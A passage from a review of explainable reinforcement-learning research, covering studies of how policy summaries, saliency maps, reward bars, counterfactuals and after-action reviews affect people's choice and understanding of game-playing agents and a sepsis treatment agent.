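where s is the unknown state and u(a,s) is the payoff. (This u is a payoff function and has nothing to do with the chance of understanding above.) The value of the signal is $R_V$ minus what she would earn without any signal.

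They then prove that an explanation has no value to this reasoner if she already has the model's input and its prediction. The explanation is computed from those two things, so it adds no information about the state. Explanations can therefore help only people who don't fully use the information they have. Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation can help such a person if she can infer the unknown state more easily from it than from the raw information.

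Their definitions also apply to choosing between agents, although their applications don't include it. The action is the agent a person picks, the unknown state is how well each agent will do, and the payoff is the chosen agent's result. An ideal reasoner who had the full policies and knew the rules of the game could calculate both agents' values and would need no explanation. The Pacman participants had only five screens per agent, so the counterfactuals could give them new information about the policies. The images made it easier to infer a strategy from the screens, but no easier to work out how many points that strategy would earn.

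Guo and colleagues distinguish three quantities that researchers can measure:

- The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain by using all the available information about each case.
- The human-complementary value is the part of this gain that people's unaided decisions do not already capture.
- The behavioural value is what people actually gain when they receive the explanation, compared with people who don't. It can be negative.

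The theoretic value shows whether a choice is worth studying. A person who always picks the higher scorer of the blue-ghost and fear-ghosts agents gains 546 points a game over guessing. Always picking the longer survivor of the blue-ghost and power pill agents gains her only six steps over guessing. No explanation could make a useful difference to that second choice, so Huber and colleagues were right to leave it out.

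The behavioural value of an explanation depends on how results are measured. Counting correct choices treats every mistake as equally bad. The participant who believes that survivors score more ties with a guesser at 2.5 correct answers if she tosses a coin on the question her belief leaves open. But the agents she picks for the three questions about points would earn about 817 fewer points in total than the guesser's, and those she picks for the two survival questions would last about 5,800 steps longer, so whether she does better than the guesser depends on the task.

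Guo and colleagues tried their method on two earlier experiments in which people made decisions with an AI model's help. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Their unaided judgements captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, leaving much room for improvement. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting words at random raised it by 7. Much of the improvement may therefore have had little to do with what the explanations revealed about the model.

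In the other experiment, participants judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations added almost no information beyond what the participants' own decisions already captured, and they changed accuracy by between -2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure before the experiment. But they did the calculation after the results were known, so the method's ability to predict still needs to be tested on new experiments.

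## How the behaviour people are shown affects their choice

In at least four experiments, people picked the better agent more often with some explanations than with others. Most of the gain came from changing which moments of the agents' behaviour they saw. A minute of video shows a tiny part of what an agent does, and a badly chosen minute can make a strong agent and a weak one look the same.

### Picking the moments that matter most

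Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, which scores each moment by the gap between the agent's best and worst action values, builds its summary while the agent plays. In their experiments, this meant 50 games:

1. At every step, the program calculates the gap and compares it with the smallest gap among the clips already in the summary.
2. If the new gap is larger, the new moment replaces that clip. While the summary has fewer than five clips, the program adds the new moment in any case.
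3. The program saves the steps that led up to the moment and the ten that followed, so viewers also see how it turned out.
4. It then ignores the next 50 steps, which keeps the clips from overlapping.

The summary can still fill up with near-copies. Suppose it has a clip of two ghosts cornering Pacman, with a gap of 90, and a clip of Pacman reaching a power pill, with a gap of 40. A second cornering with a gap of 70 would replace the power pill clip. Amir and Amir's variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, has a diversity rule to prevent this. It compares each new moment only with the most similar clip in the summary. The second cornering has a smaller gap than the first, so it is left out and the power pill clip stays.

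Huber and colleagues had to change the importance formula for their 2021 study, which used the Atari version of Pacman. This version has nine joystick actions, some of which overlap: "up-left" often does the same as "left". Two of their three agents largely neglected some of the actions and so had learned little about them. The lowest value could therefore be arbitrary, and the researchers measured the gap to the second-best action instead:

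$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \operatorname*{second\text{-}highest}_a Q(s,a).$$

This formula has its own weakness. If going right would be fatal but "left" and "up-left" are both safe and have almost the same value, the gap will be small even though the choice matters.

Amir and Amir tested their summaries only on the choices people made, and paid participants a bonus for picking the better of two Pacman agents. In the first experiment, 40 people compared low-, medium- and high-quality agents in pairs, using three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS clips, clips from random points in the agent's play, and the first clips of its play. The first clips led to the worst choices. In the second experiment, with 48 new participants, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries replaced the first clips.

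People picked the better agent significantly more often when shown clips from either version of HIGHLIGHTS than when shown the other clips. Adding the diversity rule improved their choices further on the hardest pair of agents. Huber and colleagues, who later described these experiments, identify that pair as the medium and high agents in their text but as the low and medium agents in a chart caption.

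### Better clips and saliency maps in the same experiment

The 2021 study tested both how people choose between agents and how well they understand them, using agents trained with different rewards. Huber and colleagues rewarded one agent with the game's usual points and another only for eating power pills. A third, the fear-ghosts agent, earned the usual points but lost 100 whenever a ghost ate it.

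The researchers recruited 133 people and divided them into four groups. Two groups watched clips from random points in each agent's play, and two watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. One group of each kind also saw saliency maps, as a green overlay on the video. Because a single random set of clips could be unusually good or bad, they made ten random sets and spread them across the participants.

Participants first described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it. Each correct object added a point, and wrong ones subtracted up to a point. Participants then chose the better player from each of the three pairs. The averages below exclude people who hadn't watched the videos.

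| Group | Correct choices, out of 3 | Understanding (objects) |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.63 | 1.50 |
| Random clips with saliency maps | 1.95 | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 2.10 | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with saliency maps | 2.13 | 2.55 |

Without saliency maps, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips chose correctly more often than those who saw random clips (p = 0.014) and understood the agents' strategies better (p = 0.008). They were right 70% of the time, while the random-clip group did little better than chance, which would give 1.5 correct choices. The size of each effect was measured with the rank-biserial correlation, which pairs every member of one group with every member of the other and subtracts the share of pairs in which the first scored lower from the share in which the first scored higher. It was 0.30 for choice and 0.34 for understanding, so choice improved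 nearly as much as understanding.

Among people who saw saliency maps, replacing random clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips sharply improved understanding, with an effect of 0.58, but the effect on choice was only 0.13 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.180). This resembles the result of the 2023 counterfactual study, except that here the group with the poorest understanding was already choosing fairly well. People who saw random clips with saliency maps named the fewest correct objects but made nearly as many correct choices as the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV groups.

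Adding saliency maps did not significantly improve performance on either task. The result closest to significance was for choice with random clips, where the average rose from 1.63 to 1.95 (p = 0.062). For understanding with random clips, the test for an improvement gave p = 0.965. A test for a decline would have given roughly p = 0.035, so the maps may have misled people about which objects mattered, though nobody had predicted this.

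With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, people's written descriptions of strategies scored somewhat higher when they had saliency maps (2.13 against 1.50, p = 0.088). Most of the improvement came from people writing that the agent attended to the area around Pacman. The answer key counted this as correct for all three agents, so it couldn't help anyone choose between them.

Participants made little use of the maps, mentioning them in fewer than a third of their explanations in the understanding task and even less often when choosing. Some found the overlay hard to follow in a moving video. The researchers' technical checks also showed that the maps depended on what the network had learned but hardly varied with the action, so a viewer could learn little from them about why Pacman went left and not right.

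### The participants with AI training

The saliency maps looked more useful among people who said they had taken a course on AI or did AI research. Of these 19 people, 17 remained in the choice task. Those who saw saliency maps averaged 2.25 correct choices with random clips and 2.5 with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips without maps averaged 1.6.

These averages come from groups of four, four and five people, who made 9 correct choices out of 12, 10 out of 12, and 8 out of 15. Two or three different answers would have changed how the groups compare. Huber and colleagues had not planned the comparison and did not test it for significance. The participants, who were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, also reported their own training, and more of them claimed to do AI research than to have taken a course.

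The same results from a larger group would still not show that domain expertise helps. These people knew about AI, which may have made a saliency map easier for them to read, but they did not necessarily know more than others about how to score points in Pacman.

### Clips of the moments when two agents disagree

HIGHLIGHTS summarises each agent separately, so the clips can hide how two agents differ. Even if the clips show different situations, a viewer can't see what the other agent would have done there. Amitai and Amir therefore built an algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, that looks for situations in which the agents part ways:

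1. One agent, the leader, plays the game. At each step, the program also checks which action the other agent would take in the same situation.
2. When the two actions differ, so that $\pi_1(s) \neq \pi_2(s)$, the program lets the second agent play on from there for a few steps and records where it ends up.
3. It puts the game back to the point of disagreement, and the leader continues. Each disagreement now has two paths, one for each agent.
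4. After ten games, the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up at all.
5. The program ranks the disagreements by importance, discards those that overlap too much, and turns the top five into clips that show both agents on the same screen.

A disagreement is important if it leads the agents to situations of very different value. Overtaking a car on the left or on the right is a disagreement too, but a few steps later both agents may be in the same place. To measure this, the program first rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, since different agents may use different scales. The value V(s) of a situation is then the sum of the two agents' highest rescaled values there, and the importance of a disagreement is

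$$\text{Im} = \left|V(s_1) - V(s_2)\right|,$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the situations the two agents have reached at the end of their paths.

Suppose the first agent ends up in a spot that the two agents value at 0.8 and 0.7, and the second agent ends up in one they value at 0.2 and 0.1. The importance is (0.8 + 0.7) − (0.2 + 0.1) = 1.2, which is high because both agents rate the first spot as much better than the second.

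If the agents have different goals, the formula can miss a major difference between them. Suppose one Pacman agent hunts ghosts and the other avoids them. The hunter ends up beside a ghost, a position it values at 0.9 and the cautious agent values at 0.3. The cautious agent ends up in a far corner, which it values at 0.9 and the hunter values at 0.3. The two agents' values add up to 1.2 for each position, so the importance is zero, although a user who cares about points or survival would want to see this clip. The formula is better suited to finding differences in skill between agents with the same goal.

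Amitai and Amir first tested their clips on a choice between agents of this kind. Three agents had trained on the same rewards to play Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river, and all played reasonably well. The expert averaged 110,000 points, an agent that was worse at detecting oncoming cars averaged 55,000, and one with half as much training averaged 50,000. The researchers showed 74 people either HIGHLIGHTS or DISAGREEMENTS clips and asked them to pick the better agent from each pair.

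With HIGHLIGHTS, participants often chose wrongly. Several thought the expert was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs. For each pair of agents, significantly more people chose correctly with DISAGREEMENTS (p < 0.001 for the two pairs that included the expert, p = 0.018 for the two weaker agents). The right answer for the weaker pair is a little uncertain, since the two averages are close and each comes from only ten games.

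Some of the gain may come from the layout rather than the choice of moments. People in the DISAGREEMENTS group saw both agents in one picture, starting from the same spot, while the HIGHLIGHTS group had to compare two separate videos. No group saw ordinary moments with both agents in one picture, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the moments from that of the layout.

The second experiment tested how well people understood the agents. Forty-five people watched clips of cars on a simulated highway and said which of two agents showed a trait more strongly, such as driving fast or keeping its distance. Everyone saw both DISAGREEMENTS and HIGHLIGHTS clips. They did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS for one pair of agents (p = 0.014), but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car all happened to show it in the rightmost lane. On one question about another pair, they did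 somewhat worse with DISAGREEMENTS, though not significantly. In those clips, one car had an empty lane ahead and drove so fast that it seemed to care little about distance.

The same method clearly improved participants' choice of agent in Frogger but did little for their understanding of agents in the highway task, the reverse of the 2023 counterfactual study's results. In Frogger, participants only had to see which frog got further, whereas the highway task required them to work out what each car's reward function favoured.

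### Ranking six agents

If the best agent is too expensive, a buyer may need to know which comes second or third. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, extended the choice task by asking ten people to rank six agents from best to worst. The study did not test understanding separately.

The agents played a variant of tic-tac-toe on a nine-by-four board, in which a player needs four in a row to win. The researchers trained one agent, copied its neural network, and added random noise to the weights of one layer in each copy to make it play worse. From 24 damaged copies, they picked five of clearly different quality. To determine the true ranking, they ran a tournament in which each pair of agents played 1,000 games. The undamaged agent won 4,470 of its 5,000 games, and the weakest copy won 503.

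Participants picked two agents at a time and stepped through their games. They could consult three kinds of chart, all based on the score an agent gave each square, which was its estimated chance of winning from there minus its estimated chance of losing. After each game, they wrote down what they noticed and rated both agents, and they could revise their ranking as often as they liked.

Two of the ten participants ranked all six agents correctly. One of them spent nearly the whole session on a single kind of chart, while the other used different kinds for long stretches. Participants put 2.9 agents in the right place on average, compared with an average of one for a random order. Seven correctly placed the best agent, and seven the worst, but only three correctly placed the third or the fourth.

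Dodge and colleagues call the smallest difference between agents that an explanation lets people detect its "explanation resolution". Telling the middle agents apart would have required a very high resolution. In the tournament, the third agent beat the fourth by only 526 games to 474. Someone who watched ten games between them would see the weaker agent win at least five about 56% of the time.

The correct order also depends on what counts as better. The fourth agent won more tournament games than the fifth, but the fifth won more often against an opponent that moved at random (81% of games versus 73%). Because all ten participants had the charts and could also see who won each game, it's impossible to tell from the study how much the charts helped.

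### Explanations of what an agent prefers

Several newer methods make an agent's preferences easier to see, but their developers have tested them only on understanding. One is reward decomposition. It splits an agent's Q-value into a separate part for each kind of reward:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

For a car on the simulated highway, the expected reward might be split into parts for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right, which viewers see as coloured bars. If the car changes lanes and the "speeding up" bar is the tallest, it is probably trying to overtake another car. Unlike a saliency map, which the researchers calculate after training, the bars show values that the agent uses to choose its actions.

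*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* tested the bars in two experiments, one on the highway with 127 people and one on Pacman with 159. Participants judged which of two rewards an agent preferred, or whether it was indifferent between them. In both experiments, those who saw bars next to still images gave significantly more correct answers than those who watched videos without bars. In Pacman, choosing the situations with HIGHLIGHTS helped only the people who saw no bars. On the highway, it made no significant difference.

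Combining bars with HIGHLIGHTS scenes may help when an agent's preferences are close. One car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People shown the combination judged its preferences correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for those shown bars with random scenes and 26% for those shown only HIGHLIGHTS videos. The uncertainty ranges for the first two groups overlap widely.

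The bars nearly gave participants the answers, and the researchers acknowledge that the method may have suited their task too well. It is less clear how much the bars would help somebody choose an agent, because they show what each agent expects to gain by its own scoring. In Pacman, one agent's weight on blue ghosts was 1,000 times another's, so the heights of two agents' bars may not be comparable.

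Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, show what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently. Their program makes the agent take its second-best action once and then lets it continue as usual for seven steps. In the video, a red rectangle shows this alternative moving away from the green car, which follows the original plan. At first the researchers picked situations with large gaps between Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does, but in those the car usually steered straight back to its old path, so the two versions looked almost the same. They had more success with the importance formula from DISAGREEMENTS, which compares where the two paths end.

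In the first experiment, 115 people judged the preferences of three cars. Those who saw both the alternative paths and the reward bars were right 64% of the time, compared with 45% for bars alone, 42% for alternative paths alone and 31% for a summary without either. In a second experiment, 49 people tried all three kinds of explanation, with similar results. They were right 63% of the time with the combination, but they always saw it last and may have improved with practice.

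The combination led to the most correct answers, but 53% of the second group ranked it last, and 57% ranked the alternative paths alone first. One participant found the combination too confusing, and Amitai and colleagues suspect that it demanded too much mental effort. They did not ask anyone to choose a car.

### Summaries written by a language model

With all these methods, the viewer has to work out the pattern from a few examples. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to do this instead. They recorded 50 games by an agent that had to find a key and unlock a door in a small grid world. They used simple rules to turn each situation and action into a sentence. GPT-4 Turbo then summarised the agent's behaviour from the whole record, including the rewards.

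The researchers generated ten summaries for each agent and represented each one numerically to compare their meanings. The summaries closest to the average representation tended to be vague and those furthest from it very specific, so the researchers chose the fifth closest.

The summaries were checked against the opinions of six experts, graduate students in reinforcement learning who described the agents from videos. Counting partial matches as half, the summaries covered about 81% of the points the experts made, and the experts accepted about 82% of the points in the summaries. All the experts rejected the statement that an agent frequently checked for walls.

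In the user study, 192 people compared the written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos, and 75.5% preferred the text. They then took an understanding test in which they read a summary or watched a video and picked the matching agent from three short clips. Readers were not significantly more accurate than viewers for any of the three agents, though for one agent they were significantly more confident.

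### Do people choose better when they can see the results?

In the studies where choice improved, viewers could see at least some of the results of the agents' decisions. The table shows how much of the results each kind of material let viewers see.

| Material | Test | Effect on choice | What viewers could see of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS clips, Pacman | Choice; both in 2021 | Better, except between the groups with saliency maps | What happened just after each key moment |
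| Saliency maps on clips | Both | No significant gain | Nothing beyond the clips |
| DISAGREEMENTS clips | Choice in Frogger, understanding on the highway | Better than HIGHLIGHTS | Where both agents got to from the same start |
| Charts and games, six altered agents | Choice | Unknown, as there was no comparison group | Who won |
| Counterfactual screens, 2023 | Both | No gain | Nothing, as the screens were still images |
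| Reward bars, alternative paths, written summaries | Understanding | Unknown | Expected rewards, a short alternative path, or a description |

The Frogger experiments fit this idea best. Before their main study, Amitai and Amir found that HIGHLIGHTS helped people choose between agents of very different skill. It failed when all the agents played decently and the separate clips gave little sign of which would score more. People chose better between those same agents when the clips showed which one got further.

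The evidence on saliency maps fits less well. The maps add no information about results, yet people who saw random clips may have chosen better with the maps than without them. If that gain is real, something other than information about results can also improve people's choices. Three of the methods were never tested on a choice task, so they provide no evidence on whether a clearer view of an agent's preferences would have been enough to improve choices.

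The contrast between the 2021 and 2023 Pacman studies is also hard to interpret, because the first used video and the second used still images, but their agents differed too. In 2023, the fear-ghosts agent earned reward only for staying alive. In 2021, it still earned the game's usual points, and the researchers' answer key listed eating blue ghosts as part of its strategy. Someone who believed that a careful agent scores well would therefore have been less wrong about the 2021 agent. This difference in agents, rather than the change from video to still images, could explain some of the difference in people's choices.

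Short clips can also mislead people about an agent's results, as when the best frog looked indecisive. Each clip in the 2021 study covered 21 steps, which is long enough to show an agent escaping from a ghost but far too short to show that it will survive for thousands of steps while scoring very little.

A written summary can cover much more time. The one for the most capable agent in the grid world gave the agent's usual finishing time as 15 to 25 steps, and its measured average was 20. A reader who wanted the fastest agent could compare such figures without having to work out anything from the strategy. Admoni and colleagues had three agents that unlocked the door in 93%, 77% and 0% of their games, but they asked participants only to recognise the agents, not to say which they would use.

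## Whether domain expertise closes the gap

Huber and colleagues suspected that people in the 2023 Pacman study chose badly because they didn't know which strategies work well in the game. If so, an explanation should improve the choices of people who know this and do little for everyone else. The experiments below didn't test this, because none compared how experts and novices choose between agents with and without explanations. But they show how people who know a domain use explanations of agents, and why they may reject what an agent proposes.

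### Knowing the rules, the domain or AI

Someone who knows the rules of Pacman knows that a power pill makes the ghosts edible for a while. Someone with domain expertise also knows that hunting those ghosts usually earns more points than hiding from them. A person trained in AI may know what a Q-value is without ever having played the game.

A person can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. Everyone in the 2023 study passed a quiz on the rules but could still have believed that surviving longer brings more points. In the 2021 study, the few people who seemed to benefit from saliency maps had training in AI, but not necessarily in Pacman.

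Researchers rarely measure domain expertise directly. Most ask how much people have played similar games, which is a weak substitute, especially when the researchers invented the game. Someone who has played strategy games for hundreds of hours still has to learn what wins in a new one. In the 2025 study in which people matched Ms. Pacman agents to their goals, participants' backgrounds were only weakly linked to their accuracy.

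### What gaming experience added

Researchers at Oregon State University ran a series of experiments with real-time strategy games, in which players manage resources and armies without taking turns. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) reports the first, which simplified the genre to a series of single decisions. An agent controlled a tank surrounded by four quadrants and had to attack one object at a time. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when its own side took damage. A large fort was worth more points than a small one but did more damage to the tank, and that damage carried over to the next map.

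The 124 participants had never taken an AI course, and none was majoring in computer science. One group saw no explanations, one saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, and one saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its move and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent worked. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on four ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies and not friends, and prefers large, healthy targets.

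People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than those who saw none (p = 0.005). Anderson and colleagues also checked whether playing real-time strategy games for at least ten hours, which 97 of the participants had done, helped. The table gives the correlation between this experience and each score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The numbers of inexperienced people were calculated from the published percentages.

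| Group | People without the experience | Correlation with description score | Correlation with prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5 of 31 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Saliency maps | 10 of 31 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Reward bars | 8 of 32 | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Both | 4 of 30 | −0.19 | −0.06 |

Experienced players gave better descriptions than newcomers only among people who had no reward bars. Perhaps newcomers learned from the bars what experienced players would have guessed, for instance that the agent aims for a high total score. A rough calculation suggests that chance would seldom produce such a large difference between the groups with and without bars (p of about 0.01). But the comparison depends on only 27 inexperienced people, five of whom were in the group without explanations.

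If the pattern is real, explanations and experience partly substituted for each other, which complicates the prediction from the Pacman study. Experts may already recognise an agent's strategy by watching it, so they have less to learn from an explanation, even though they are best able to use what they learn.

The earlier model, in which people who haven't understood the agents guess, shows how this could look in an experiment. Novices who judge results no better than chance choose correctly 50% of the time, with or without an explanation. Suppose experts judge results correctly 90% of the time, and the explanation raises their understanding only from 60% to 70%. The experts then choose correctly 78% of the time instead of 74%. Expertise would explain most of the difference in choices and the explanation very little, although Huber and colleagues would have been right about what the novices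 lacked.

Gaming experience was almost unrelated to how well participants predicted the agent's moves, possibly because knowing how a good player behaves can mislead people about a particular agent. In some situations an enemy tank threatened a friendly city, and many participants expected the agent to attack the tank. One wrote that "before attacking you need to save your territory first". But the agent ignored enemy tanks unless it had no other enemy to attack, and none of the six kinds of reward in its training was for damaging one. In one such situation, fewer than a quarter of participants predicted the move correctly, and about two-thirds of those who did had seen the reward bars.

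### A structured review for people who know the domain

Even with good explanations, people have to work out for themselves how to assess an agent. The US Army faced a similar problem with soldiers, and in the mid-1970s it introduced the after-action review, a guided discussion of what happened in an exercise and why. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted it for people who know a domain and need to decide when to rely on an agent. The procedure has seven steps:

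1. A facilitator explains the domain and how the assessment will work.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. The assessor says what should happen in the next few rounds.
4. The assessor watches those rounds and describes what happened.
5. The assessor says why it happened, and then sees the agent's explanation.
6. The assessor says whether they would let the agent make such decisions on their behalf, and what they would change.
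7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 through the game, the assessor considers what went well, what went badly and what could be done differently.

In the third step, people have to commit to a view before they see the agent's move, so that they don't just go along with it. The sixth step is closest to a choice task, because people are asked whether they would hand over the decision.

Dodge and colleagues tried the procedure with 11 students and then with another 22, all familiar with real-time strategy games. The agent played a version of StarCraft II in which each side buys buildings that send troops down two lanes towards the enemy base. The full explanation was a tree diagram of the moves the agent had considered and the replies and resulting situations it predicted.

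In the second group, half the students saw the full tree and half saw only the agent's possible moves and a value for each. Those with the full tree made 48 comments that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the others. Students with the full tree could compare the agent's predictions with what later happened. One noticed, for example, that the agent had expected the wrong troops.

More experienced players seemed harder to convince than less experienced ones, who criticised the agent less. Two of the experienced players were particularly critical, and one objected that the agent's four highest-rated moves were not the best four. These two may have spotted real weaknesses or simply disliked moves they wouldn't have made, but two people are too few to establish a pattern.

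Dodge and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment that comes closer to testing expertise and choice. Kim and colleagues asked 20 experienced StarCraft II players to play against competing programs and rank them. The players' judgements differed from the evaluations used in AI competitions and depended heavily on how good the players were. Skill at the game can therefore change how people rank agents, but a ranking that differs from a competition's may still suit what the players wanted.

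### Whether the review helped people find faults

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested the procedure on 65 people who had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours and had no training in AI. Everyone looked for problems in the same agent's reasoning, using the same tree diagrams. The researchers told them beforehand that the agent would lose. About half answered the review's questions as they worked, while the others only described the agent's actions and any problems they saw.

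The diagrams contained ten known faults, based on real errors the agent made. In one, the agent predicted that its opponent would have two "immortals", a type of troop, though the opponent had only one building to produce them and each building makes one per round. In another, it estimated a 0.1% chance of winning after one move and a more than 99% chance after an almost identical move.

| | With the review (33 people) | Without it (32 people) |
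|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall: share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Precision: share of reports that matched a fault | 18% | 12% |

All three differences were statistically significant, though the difference in precision only barely so (p = 0.046). The paper's statement that reviewers were almost six times as likely to find a fault is based on an odds ratio; on average, they found about three times as many faults. They still missed more than three-quarters of them.

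The low precision is less bad than it looks, because the researchers had told participants that anything they considered a problem was a problem, and some unmatched reports may have been sensible objections to the agent's strategy. The two groups also differed in more than the questions they answered. Those using the review could label the faults they found and had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, and any of these differences could have helped.

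The experiment provides little evidence about domain expertise because it had no group of novices. Finding many of the faults also required knowledge of the rules rather than of which strategies win. For example, a person could notice an impossible number of immortals without knowing whether immortals are worth buying. Someone who is good at finding faults may also still choose the wrong agent, because an agent with ten faults can beat one with two if the ten rarely affect its moves.

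The Oregon group summarised this work in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues. They organised it around the question of when a user would want the agent to play for them, which is what somebody choosing an agent needs to know. But the studies they summarised scored people's descriptions, predictions, comments and fault reports, not whether people handed the right decisions to the agent. Dodge and colleagues asked the first 11 students whether they would let the agent decide for them, and used the answers to gauge how deeply the students were thinking. They dropped the question for the next 22 students, and Khanna and colleagues left it out of the controlled experiment. The summary also calls the reviewers' recall "high", although it was 23%.

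### Experienced gamers working with an agent

One experiment tentatively suggests that explanations might even get in the way of experienced people. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026), 38 people played Overcooked, a cooking game, with an agent as their partner. The agent chose a small task, such as putting an onion in a pot, and then carried it out. It announced these tasks as text or speech in two groups and announced nothing in a third.

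People without explanations averaged 125 points, and those with them averaged 114 (p = 0.136). The effect of explanations could be anywhere from a loss of 25 points to a gain of 4, based on a rough calculation from these results. People who heard the announcements improved fastest, by 11 points a session compared with 5 in the silent group, but this difference could also be due to chance.

Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that expertise may affect how useful explanations are, since expert gamers can find an efficient way to play without being told what their partner is doing. Their data can't show this because 92% of participants rated their familiarity with games at 6 or more out of 10, leaving no group of novices for comparison. General gaming experience also isn't expertise in Overcooked. And a person who has to cook while listening to an agent has less attention to spare than someone choosing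 between agents at leisure.

### Intensive-care clinicians and a sepsis agent

Clinicians have the kind of expertise that hours of gaming only approximate. They know which treatments usually help and have seen what happens when one fails. When treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they face hard decisions about intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

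A reinforcement-learning agent called the AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. It learned from hospital records, which its developers divided into four-hour periods. For each period, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and picks the combination of doses, out of 25, that it estimates is best for survival.

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt this agent and tested it with 24 intensive-care clinicians. Each clinician decided on treatment for four real patients from a database:

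1. For the first patient, they had no AI recommendation.
2. For the second, they saw the recommendation as text.
3. For the third, they also saw which of the patient's measurements had most influenced the state the agent assigned.
4. For the fourth, they saw the text with scores for five possible treatments, and how often clinicians had chosen each for similar patients.

The clinicians rated the recommendation 0.83 points more useful, on a seven-point scale, when they saw the influential measurements than when they saw text alone (p = 0.018). Practice may explain some of the difference, because the explanations always came later. But the clinicians agreed fully with the agent in about 42% of decisions (ten of 24) whichever version they saw, compared with 33% (eight of 24) without seeing its recommendation.

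The researchers looked for patients for whom the agent's recommendation differed from what most clinicians in the database had done, but for two of the four patients, the recommendation matched what most senior physicians in the study chose without help. Clinicians could agree with the agent in those two cases without accepting unusual advice, so the overall rate of agreement doesn't measure only how they respond to such advice.

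Their comments while deciding are more informative. Seven of the 24 were never influenced by the agent, including a trainee with less than a year's experience in intensive care. Two accepted some part of its advice every time, and three accepted either all of the advice or none of it in each decision. The other twelve did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. They might accept the fluids but refuse the vasopressor, change a dose, or postpone part of the treatment until they saw how the patient responded.

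### Rejecting a strategy because it is unfamiliar

Eight clinicians said they expected the agent to follow the guidelines, which recommend fluids first and vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. When it recommended vasopressors early, one objected, "We never jump straight to vasopressors." Another began to lose faith in the system. Five compared its advice with their own habits, and some assumed it had learned from less skilled clinicians.

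They may have rejected better treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues cite some evidence that early vasopressors can help, and a shift in expert opinion towards them. But nobody knows whether the agent was right about these patients. Because no one followed its policy, researchers can only estimate from old records how it would have worked, and critics argue that those estimates may be biased.

Some objections were clearly well founded. The agent once recommended 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". The agent's dose levels were probably all low because the developers had divided past doses into equally common levels, and clinicians give little fluid in most four-hour periods. Eleven clinicians also wanted information that the agent didn't have, such as how the patient responded to having their legs raised, which helps show whether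 more fluid would help.

The explanations did little to help the clinicians tell good unfamiliar advice from bad. The chart of influential measurements showed why the agent put a patient in a certain state, but not why a treatment should work for patients in that state. One clinician couldn't see why low blood urea was a reason to give fluids, and went against the advice. The treatment scores were more relevant to whether a treatment would work. A clinician who took a higher score to mean that patients had done better followed the advice, although the score was only the agent's estimate.

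Developers can make an agent less strange to experts by restricting what it may do. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the AI Clinician's developers write that they allowed it only decisions that clinicians already made fairly often. Its advice could still seem odd, because a common treatment may be unusual for a particular patient. The restriction also limits how much the agent can improve on current practice. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) also explains that clinicians need recommendations similar enough to their own to seem safe but different enough to improve care. The researchers therefore measured separately whether clinicians would choose a treatment and whether they would find it acceptable, though they had tried this with only three consultants.

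### Two opposite effects on choice

Experts can often work out what a strategy will achieve, but they may underrate one they have never seen succeed. Whether expertise improves their choices therefore depends on how often the better agent uses an unfamiliar strategy. Suppose experts who have understood two agents pick the better one 90% of the time when its strategy is familiar and 30% of the time when it isn't. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the two effects combine. The last column uses the earlier model and assumes that an explanation raises understanding from 30% to 60%.

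| How often the better agent's strategy is unfamiliar | Chance that an expert judges rightly once she understands | Effect of the explanation on right choices |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | +12 points |
| A quarter of the time | 75% | +7.5 points |
| Two-thirds of the time | 50% | None |
| Always | 30% | −6 points |

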